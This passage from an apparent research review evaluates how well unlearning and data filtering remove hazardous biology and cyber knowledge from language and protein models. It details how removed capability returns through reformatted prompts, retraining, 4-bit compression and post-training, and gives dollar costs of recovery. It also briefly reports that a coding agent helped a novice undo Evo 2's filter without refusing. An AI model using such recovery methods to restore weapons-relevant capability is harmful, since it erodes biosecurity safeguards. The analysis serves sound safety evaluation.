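Before unlearning, the model's average success rate was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had made the facts only slightly harder to extract. Yet all four methods easily cleared the Forget Quality pass mark of 0.05 that Turani and colleagues used for TOFU. The two results differ partly because Forget Quality compares only probabilities, not the answers the model writes. With only 40 questions, the comparison could also miss a moderate difference.

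The security news site eSecurity Planet wrote in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) that researchers had recovered the facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". That figure is RMU's average, the highest of the four methods. It means that about 270 of 320 responses, from 40 questions each asked in eight styles, scored above 0.2. It is not the share of facts recovered, because each question counts eight times and a response can pass by revealing only part of an answer. RMU also had the lowest Forget Quality, the standard score, so no method combined a near-perfect Forget Quality with an 84.3% success rate. SimNPO came closest, with a Forget Quality of 0.999 and a success rate of 74.7%.

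The judge's scores are also somewhat unreliable. One team member checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the disagreements, the SimNPO model wrote that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. In the invented biography, they are a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the response 0.739. All three RMU responses in the check scored between 0.189 and 0.214, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed how some of them were classified. Ten hand-picked responses can't establish the judge's error rate, but they are a reason to treat RMU's figure with caution.

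Gupta and colleagues compare these rates only with those of the model before unlearning. Running the same prompts on a model never trained on the two authors would have shown how many successes were lucky guesses. The paper's main example is the SimNPO model's correct reply that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Guessing is a poor explanation for some other responses. For instance, the AltPO model repeated almost word for word the invented claim that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

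With every method, multiple-choice questions drew out the fewest facts. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, WMDP's multiple-choice format understates what a model can reveal. Plain questions in seven other languages succeeded in 33 of 1,116 cases, or about 3%. However, the team judged those responses by how many words they shared with the reference answer, so that figure can't be compared with those in the table.

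Format also affects scores on hazardous subjects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested unlearned models on WMDP's biology questions, both alone and after earlier conversation. Many models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored higher after the conversation. RMU's scores were steadier, which fits the evidence on interference, because if hazardous text itself triggers the noise, earlier conversation won't prevent it. A score that stays low in every format may therefore only show that the method hides knowledge more consistently. Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), it brought back between 30.7% and 54.4% of the forgotten answers on average, across six unlearning methods.

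### Could the tests be putting the knowledge back?

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, and so may re-teach what unlearning had removed rather than reveal knowledge that was still there. They also found that results vary widely between tasks.

The concern about re-teaching applies mainly to tests that retrain the model, and ranking full answers involves no training. Deeb and Roger had addressed the concern in 2024 by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy still returned to about 88% of its original level. The concern about variation between tasks is harder to answer, since Shone and Dunlap used one cybersecurity test and Gupta and colleagues used 40 questions about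 two invented people.

Researchers claim that several later methods remove knowledge more thoroughly. Sondej and Yang (2025) say that the method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* unlearns WMDP facts robustly and without general damage, because it avoids changing the internal representations that many subjects share. RepSelect, a later method from the same two researchers and a colleague, works on a similar principle.

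*BLADE* (2026) reports that its method cut the probability of the TOFU answers the model was meant to forget to 0.01 or less while keeping the model useful, and that it ranked about as well against other methods when the questions were paraphrased. Its retraining tests were small, and each was run only once. The only other method that consistently reached such low probabilities was PDU, and Turani and colleagues had found that a PDU model wrote near-gibberish. A near-zero probability is therefore not enough to show clean removal.

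### When hiding may be enough

Suppression can still be useful when a developer serves the model and keeps the weights, because users can only send text and read the replies. If interference turns every reply about exploits into nonsense, the user gains nothing from knowledge that remains in the weights. An attacker would have to get past the suppression as well as the developer's other safeguards. But these protections may not fail independently, because a prompt that gets past a refusal may also get past the suppression. The high success rates in the TOFU experiment suggest that some kinds of suppression add little protection against a determined questioner.

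A model could rank most answers correctly and still be unable to give usable help. The evaluator supplies the right answer along with three wrong ones, so the model's choice conveys at most two bits of information. Someone planning an attack has no such list and would need the model to produce working code or a correct procedure. The 14 checkpoints are therefore evidence that unlearning failed to remove knowledge, but they don't show how much danger remained.

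Suppression gives less protection in an open-weight model, where the danger from hidden knowledge depends on how hard it is to bring back.

### What a certifier would have to measure

A high WMDP score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge the questions test, but a low score shows only that one version of the model, tested in one format, does not choose the correct multiple-choice answers. A certifier could therefore reasonably fail a model because of a high WMDP score, but could not pass one because of a low score alone.

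To check whether the format caused a low score, the certifier would need to ask the same questions in several ways, including ranked full answers and open-ended questions. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) puts its multiple-choice questions on forgotten material in six formats, each with a fifth option, "I don't know", which helps to separate recognised ignorance from guessing. The certifier would also need scores in every format for the original model and a filtered reference model. Without the reference model, nobody can tell hidden knowledge from answers that any model could work out.

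Conversations and adversarial prompts need the same comparison. If an automated judge grades the responses, people would have to check a random sample large enough to estimate its error rate. The certifier would also want to check inside the model whether hazardous text sets off abnormally strong activity in some neurons and whether the middle layers still compute the right answer. These checks require the model's weights from before and after unlearning, so an outside certifier would depend on the developer for access.

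A model can also score badly because unlearning has damaged it generally, so other tests would have to rule this out. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to as many as 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer, a problem that standard benchmarks had missed. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) proposes a score that multiplies forgetting by retained ability, after correcting both for chance. A model whose general ability has fallen to chance scores zero, however much it has forgotten. But a Llama model scores 0.29 both before and after unlearning with RMU, so a score above zero need not mean that the model has forgotten anything. The formula also still measures forgetting by low WMDP accuracy,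 although Atil and colleagues acknowledge that unlearned knowledge can often be recovered.

The certificate would also have to specify which version of the model it covers. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its parameters less precisely, so it runs on cheaper hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* warns that this can restore a substantial part of what the full-precision model seemed to have forgotten, so the certifier should test the compressed version that people will use. For open-weight models, the certifier would also need to try to restore the capability by retraining the model, and the result would depend on how much data and computation they used.

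## What does it take to bring the capability back?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can work on restoring a removed capability, and more work usually restores more of it, so a curve describes residual capability better than a single number. R(e) is the best score that someone can get from the model after spending effort e on recovery. R(0) is the released model's score, which is what most papers report. The recovery effort is the smallest e at which R(e) returns to the score from before removal. A rule that a model must score below 30% on the WMDP benchmark limits only R(0), but a rule could also require the score to stay below 30% after $1,000 of further training on published papers. That would limit a point further along the curve, and a tester can check it.

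Restoring a capability takes computation, data and skill, and an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another. If testers restore a capability for $80, anyone with the same data and skill could do it for that amount, and a better method might cost less. If the testers fail, other attempts might still succeed.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which R(0) does not predict the rest of the curve. The model sorts news articles into four topics. The experimenters made fourteen versions with one internal part set to zero, so that no information about the article reached the output. All fourteen gave bit-for-bit identical outputs. The only difference between them was that the experimenters had scaled the layer feeding the zeroed part by a factor s, which ranged from 1 to 0.

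Recovery meant retraining only the zeroed part. Each correction is proportional to s, and its effect on the output is multiplied by s again, so the capability returns at a rate proportional to s². Recovery is 400 times slower at s = 0.05 than at s = 1, and at s = 0 it never starts. But someone who could also change the shrunken layer would not face this delay. A threshold therefore has to specify both the kind and the amount of recovery it assumes.

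### A filtered language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well data filtering resists recovery. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without. They used a list of terms to flag suspect documents. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter used a classifier to keep some of them in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

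The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. When O'Brien and colleagues left the answer options out of the prompt, the filtered models scored at about chance level. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

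The ranking changed when the team tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout further training on biothreat-related scientific text, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Further training on text unrelated to biology did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

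Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Someone who already has the right document may therefore not need to restore the model's own knowledge.

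### Proteins from viruses

Filtering has proved much easier to reverse in protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a chain, much as a chatbot learns by predicting words. Biologists use the models to design proteins and judge the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights, and several have left viral data out of training as their main safeguard.

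*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured what this safeguard achieves. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They trained models from scratch on about 49 million protein sequences, using four filters, each nested inside the one before.

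| Filter | Proteins left out | Sequences removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. At each size, the team also trained a model on unfiltered data, so they knew what full recovery would look like. At the largest size, they used only the two widest filters.

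The first task was predicting hidden amino acids. Filtering made the models of every size worse at this on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

On the second task, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and Maiwald and colleagues compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For viral proteins, filtering significantly lowered the correlation only in the two largest models, by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion.

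The third task was to identify parts of a protein that lie far apart on the chain but touch when it folds. Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the models' precision by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, precision rose slightly in the two largest models.

The damage from filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered models therefore improved 36% as much, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, they improved 99% as much. As with GRAM, the larger filtered models were still better at the forbidden task than the smaller ones.

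The losses behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict amino acids among the families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident of any loss on mutations. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter had almost no effect there.

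### The cost of full recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The figures below are for predicting amino acids, after the widest filter, on the group of viral proteins that the 650-million-parameter model took longest to recover. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The dollar figures assume a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and those for the smaller models follow from the same conversion.

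| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Restoring mutation prediction cost less, about $16 to $23 in the largest model. Recovery never took more than about 0.4% of the tokens used in the original training. The proteins of most concern were also among the cheapest to restore. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on listed dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6, and restoring it on influenza A cost no more than about $2.

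The recovered models lost a little of their ability on non-viral proteins, but far less than they regained on viral ones. The team then trained a recovered model and an unfiltered one on laboratory data, and the two performed almost equally well. By that measure, recovery also restored the model's usefulness as a starting point for other work.

The computation needed to recover the capability rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Part of the rise comes from larger models using more computation per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one, so the intervals in the table imply that it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens. The number of tokens needed clearly grew between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but these results don't settle whether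 it kept growing between 650 million and 3 billion.

The team trained each model only once, used a single design, and tried only one kind of recovery. Cheaper kinds may exist. Longer training before release would probably have widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Even with these caveats, a recovery cost of $80 does not look like a serious barrier.

Inducing the capability in a larger biological model took even less time. Evo 2, a genomic model with 7 billion parameters, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report that they and their colleagues induced the missing capability in less than an hour on one H100. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the recovery was complete.

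Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that four retraining runs took about 17 hours on two processors, so one full run would take close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. That run, at 10,000 steps, is the longest anyone tried on those models. Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as what recovery takes, but for O'Brien and colleagues it was how far they had tested the models' resistance, so full recovery may cost more. Even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500 in computing.

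The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to retrain a language model. The second assumption is becoming easier to meet. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to undo Evo 2's filter in a weekend, and that the agent never refused.

### Compression to four bits

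Compressing a model can also restore a capability, even when nobody intends it to. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. Unlearning tends to change each weight very slightly, and if the change is much smaller than the gap between two of these values, the weight usually rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning. In *QUAIL* (2026), this happened to more than 99.9% of weights after standard unlearning.

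Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why the changes are so small. An unlearning method must not damage the model's other abilities by more than some amount ε, measured as a rise in loss on the retain domain. If it spreads its changes over N weights, the change to each is limited to roughly:

√(2ε ÷ (N × F))

F is the average sensitivity of that loss to a weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an ε of 0.02 and an F of around 1, the limit is about 0.0000022. The smallest gap between permitted values is about 0.00084, or roughly 380 times the limit. A method could change only about 57,000 of the 8 billion weights by that much while staying within the same limit on damage. The 380 is rough because F is an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the changes that Sadhu and colleagues measured were also 47 to 828 times too small to cross the gap.

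One paper reports tests of six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's biology questions. Methods that had substantially lowered the score lost part of that reduction when the model was compressed. The paper gives the rebound as up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. Other methods kept their reductions, but at their usual settings these averaged only 1.6 points, so there was little for compression to reverse. The paper's own method, MANSU, changes only about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change that rounding would erase. With MANSU, the WMDP score fell a further 4 points after compression, while the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

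Estimates of how much knowledge compression restores vary widely. On MUSE's news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original knowledge at full precision and about 54% after compression to 4 bits. *QUAIL* reports recovery rates above 80% in some settings. The rebound on hazardous biology was only a few points, so figures from news articles can't be assumed to apply to weapons knowledge. Filtered models should not have this problem, since they have no earlier knowledge for rounding to restore.

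### Further training by the developer

Developers also train a model after its main training to make it follow instructions and solve problems. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how this later training affects capability removal in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

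REX adds new experts to a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains. Unlike GRAM, REX doesn't require training a model from scratch.

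Jin and colleagues compared REX with methods that unlearn in place, before and after 250 million tokens of standard post-training. The original model scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Score after removal | Score after post-training | Above-chance reduction after removal | Above-chance reduction after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 67% | 8% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 87% | 69% |

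A certificate based on RMU's first score would have been out of date by the time the developer finished the model. REX kept most of its reduction but still regained 10 points. It also had an advantage, because its procedure reattaches the hazardous experts for post-training and deletes them again before release, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise end up elsewhere in the model. The result is encouraging for a developer finishing its own model, but it is weaker evidence about the public version, whose new owners would train it without those experts.

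A developer that does not release the weights can suppress the capability again after fine-tuning restores it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning undoes the unlearning from K-FADE, one of the methods in Shone and Dunlap's study. But the developer can save the change that K-FADE made to the weights and reapply it after a customer has trained the model, which brings the WMDP score back down. With an open-weight model, only whoever has downloaded the weights could reapply the change to their copy.

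A finding about one checkpoint may therefore no longer hold after compression or after training that has nothing to do with weapons. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests on each version before anyone uses it, but users of an open-weight model will make versions that the certifier never sees. For open-weight models, a certifier can at most apply the common kinds of compression and post-training before release, test the resulting versions, and report the highest score.

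### Removal before and after training

Filtering withstands far more retraining than unlearning does, 10,000 steps compared with a few hundred. GRAM, which also acts during training, resisted brief retraining about as well as filtering did.

Sondej and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directions along which a model's activations vary most when it processes hazardous biology text. Many of these directions carry general content, such as the words "virus" and "RNA", that also appears in ordinary text. Four standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of the change the researchers analysed into the top 50 of these directions. A simulated attacker retraining the model put 34% there, so the attacker's changes were in much the same place as those of the standard methods. RepSelect put only about 6% there.

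This may be why RepSelect resists relearning better than the methods it was compared with. But its tests used 282 short texts to try to restore the knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 documents, so RepSelect's results do not show that unlearning is now as robust as filtering.

Filtering's advantage may also shrink as models improve. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models with 7 billion parameters that were never trained to predict a country's capital where a text stated it. The researchers restored this training at several points. Starting from the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that an untrained model would have needed to learn the capitals, and a second needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

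The fully trained model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn false pairs, made by shuffling the capitals among the countries, as to learn the true ones. An untrained model needed only 1.3 times as many. General training had evidently brought the fully trained model close to the true answers. The models had still read the capitals' names as input, which may have helped, so this test is not quite the same as filtering. But of twelve smaller models trained without any documents on astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust, eleven regained half of the missing accuracy with 1.9% to 7.5% of the tokens that an untrained model would have needed.

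That share showed no trend with model size, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models generally needed more tokens. However, one study measured recovery of half the lost accuracy and the other measured full recovery. It remains unclear whether a filter on a frontier language model would be harder or easier to undo than the ones researchers have tested.

### When the attacker must also find the data

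Recovery costs of $50 or $80 cover only the computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get. They infer from WMDP's cost of over $200,000 that an equivalent set of dangerous data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This estimate is rough, because much of WMDP's budget presumably went on writing and checking questions, which an attacker would not need, while dangerous material may be harder to find than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

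Most of the protein data is already public, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting it out of their estimate. They are more hopeful about controlling future data, because their models mostly needed data on a viral family to do well on that family. But training on permitted laboratory data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of one filtered model's gap on viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better. Wei and colleagues also restored Evo 2's capability without the exact data the filter had removed.

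Filtering and unlearning probably differ more in how much data an attacker needs than in how much computing power. After unlearning, an attacker may need very little dangerous text. Deeb and Roger brought back forgotten facts by retraining on other facts, and Jin and colleagues saw most of the knowledge return under standard post-training. After filtering, an attacker has to supply most of what the model never saw. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not have the information and could not recognise it, and least against experts, who could put the relevant papers in the prompt.

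An attack can still be expensive when recovering the capability is cheap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway that also includes obtaining materials and building and testing the agent. The recovered capability may also be modest. GovAI judges that the retrained Evo 2 most likely poses a low risk, since other public models already outperform it. An attacker has no reason to spend $80 on recovering a capability if an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download.

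## How does a percentage reduction relate to the risk of harm?

Chen and colleagues' data filter removed 33% of a model's above-chance score on weapons questions, but it does not follow that the filter removed 33% of the risk. Anyone drawing that conclusion would need to know how the score relates to what the model can do in practice, how much that ability adds to what a person could do without the model, and how much more harm people would cause as a result. A formula for the harm that a model adds makes the missing quantities easier to see:

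expected added harm = N × (m − b) × D

N is the number of serious attempts people make, m is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, b is the chance without it, and D is the average damage from a success. The difference m − b is the model's uplift. A score on the WMDP benchmark does not measure any of these quantities.

The score presumably has some bearing on m, but even if we knew how far m had fallen, we would not know how far the uplift had fallen. Suppose a model raises someone's chance of success from 20% to 35%, and unlearning lowers it to 25%. The chance of success has fallen by 29%, but the uplift has fallen by two-thirds, from 15 percentage points to 5.

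### A task with ten steps

Harmful projects usually take many steps, and the same fall in average ability can have very different effects on the whole project. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a person using the model has a 0.9 probability of completing each one. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the person completes all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose capability removal lowers the average probability per step by 30%, from 0.9 to 0.63.

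| Where the 30% cut falls | Success before | Success after | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all ten steps | 35% | 1% | 97% |
| Entirely on three steps | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Entirely on three steps, which a textbook then supplies | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Evenly, but the steps succeed or fail together | 90% | 63% | 30% |
| Evenly, with three tries at each step | 99% | 59% | 40% |

If removal reduces the model's score to zero on three of the ten steps and leaves the other seven unchanged, the average is still 0.63, but the person can't complete the task until they find a textbook that covers those three steps as well as the model did. They could also put the missing information in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models made good use of information provided this way.

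The fourth row drops the independence assumption, because a person's competence may determine whether they get through every step or none. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance of finishing the task equals the chance of finishing one step, so it falls by 30%. This is the only one of the five cases in which the risk falls by the same percentage as the score.

In the last row, the person can try each step three times. The chance of at least one success at a step is then 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, even after removal. This assumes that the tries are independent, and that the person can tell when a step has failed and is able to repeat it. Under those conditions, repeated tries offset much of the effect of removal.

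Real tasks are more complicated than the table suggests, but a developer cannot tell from an average score which row best matches reality. That depends on which knowledge the model lost and what other resources the person has.

The same percentage reduction leaves more capability in a stronger model, and the difference grows when a task has many steps. If a task has ten steps and unlearning cuts the probability of success at each step by 30%, a model that started at 0.5 per step has a 0.003% chance of completing the task. A model that started at 0.9 has a 1% chance, and one that started at 0.99 has a 2.6% chance. A rule that required a 30% reduction would pass all three models. Similarly, among Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models, the larger ones were better at the forbidden viral tasks than the smaller ones.

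### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how much a model's knowledge helps someone who has to do the physical work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 participants also had the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

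Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but so few people finished that the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

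They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right for the models of mid-2025.

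The same generation of models helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without models had scores on four of the task sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

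The two studies used different people, tasks and scoring methods, so dividing 4.16 by 1.4 does not give a conversion rate between correct answers and laboratory performance. But if a large gain in correct answers can come with a small and uncertain gain in laboratory performance, a 33% loss of correct answers need not cause a 33% loss in laboratory performance. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Unlearning might therefore remove knowledge that novices were already failing to get from the models, and leave the novices' own performance largely unchanged.

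### Wrong advice at one step

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on one interpretation of the laboratory result, that a model's knowledge hardly matters because text cannot teach manual skill. The researchers reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting any work by hand.

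Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of these 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many of those without a workable plan had failed at a choice that requires no manual skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice about it. The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skills, since those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench.

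Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 1.4-fold estimate is therefore a poor guide to current models, and a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

If wrong advice about one choice can stop a project, then removing the right piece of knowledge from a model could prevent far more harm than the drop in its test score would suggest, while removing other knowledge could achieve very little. In the same trial, 55% of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 69% of those with them. Erasing everything a model knew about growing cells would therefore have lowered its test score without removing the help a novice most needed to get past obstacles.

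A trial could measure the effect of removal directly by giving one group the original model and another the reduced one. None of these trials did that, and it would be very hard to do well. Suppose the original model raised novices' success from 6% to 9%, and removal took away a third of that gain, leaving 8%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models. At the same cost per participant, the larger trial would cost about $300 million.

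Smaller studies have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials, including one by Anthropic with 30 experts that found no significant uplift and a laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Another controlled trial reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The studies had different participants and tasks, so an uplift figure without a description of the trial is nearly as ambiguous as a reduction without a unit.

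### From uplift to harm

Uplift also depends on what people could use instead of the model. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet. The AI developer Reflection instead compared its Beam model, before release, with Kimi K3, which was already public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model assigned to them. The study was too small for statistical significance, and because it stopped at written plans, it could not show whether any of them would work.

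Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for a decision about release, because it isolates what Beam would add to the help that people can already get. But with this baseline, the uplift from a model's residual capability can shrink because another developer publishes a more capable model, even if removal has not improved. The total risk would then have risen.

The number of attempts (N) and the damage from each success (D) are even harder to estimate. Steph Guerra of RAND asks whether a model might motivate someone to cause harm as well as help them do it. If so, removal could change how many people try, and no test of knowledge would detect that change.

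In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. That doubling would follow if a quarter of the existing risk came from people whose success rises in proportion to uplift, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and their answer is a judgement about an event on which there is little data. They did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift, so their forecast does not support assuming that risk would fall in proportion to a test score.

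Developers have so far made decisions without such an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A company can act on such a finding without knowing how large the risk is, but it cannot use the finding to work out how much a 33% reduction lowers that risk.

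### Why a fixed reduction works for juice

US food safety regulations require most makers of fruit and vegetable juice to reduce dangerous microbes by at least 99.999%, a factor of 100,000 ("5 log"). *Process controls* (eCFR, text in force in August 2026) applies this requirement to the most resistant microbe of public health significance that is likely to occur in the juice. The reduction must last for the product's whole shelf life, even under moderately poor storage.

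Some commenters asked the US Food and Drug Administration to set a limit of zero microbes in juice, but the agency required a reduction instead. FDA (2001) replied that no process can be shown to reach zero, because every test has a detection limit and a microbe may be in the bottle but not in the sample. A manufacturer can, however, show that a process reduces microbes by a given factor. AI researchers report reductions for much the same reason, but the juice rule has other support that makes the reduction protect consumers.

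The starting load of *E. coli* in juice is bounded. An expert committee considered how much might typically occur, added a hundredfold safety margin, and checked the result against a worst case of fruit contaminated with cattle faeces. If a glass of juice starts with 1,000 organisms, a 5-log process leaves an average of 0.01, or one organism in every hundred glasses. If a glass could start with 100 million, the same process would still meet the standard but would leave 1,000 organisms in the glass.

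Microbiologists can also relate dose to the risk of illness. A common model gives the chance of illness as 1 − e^(−rd), where d is the number of organisms swallowed and r is the chance that any one of them causes illness. At low doses this is nearly r × d, so dividing the dose by 100,000 divides the risk by about 100,000. FDA published no such curve with the rule, but its case is based on the principle that fewer organisms cause less illness.

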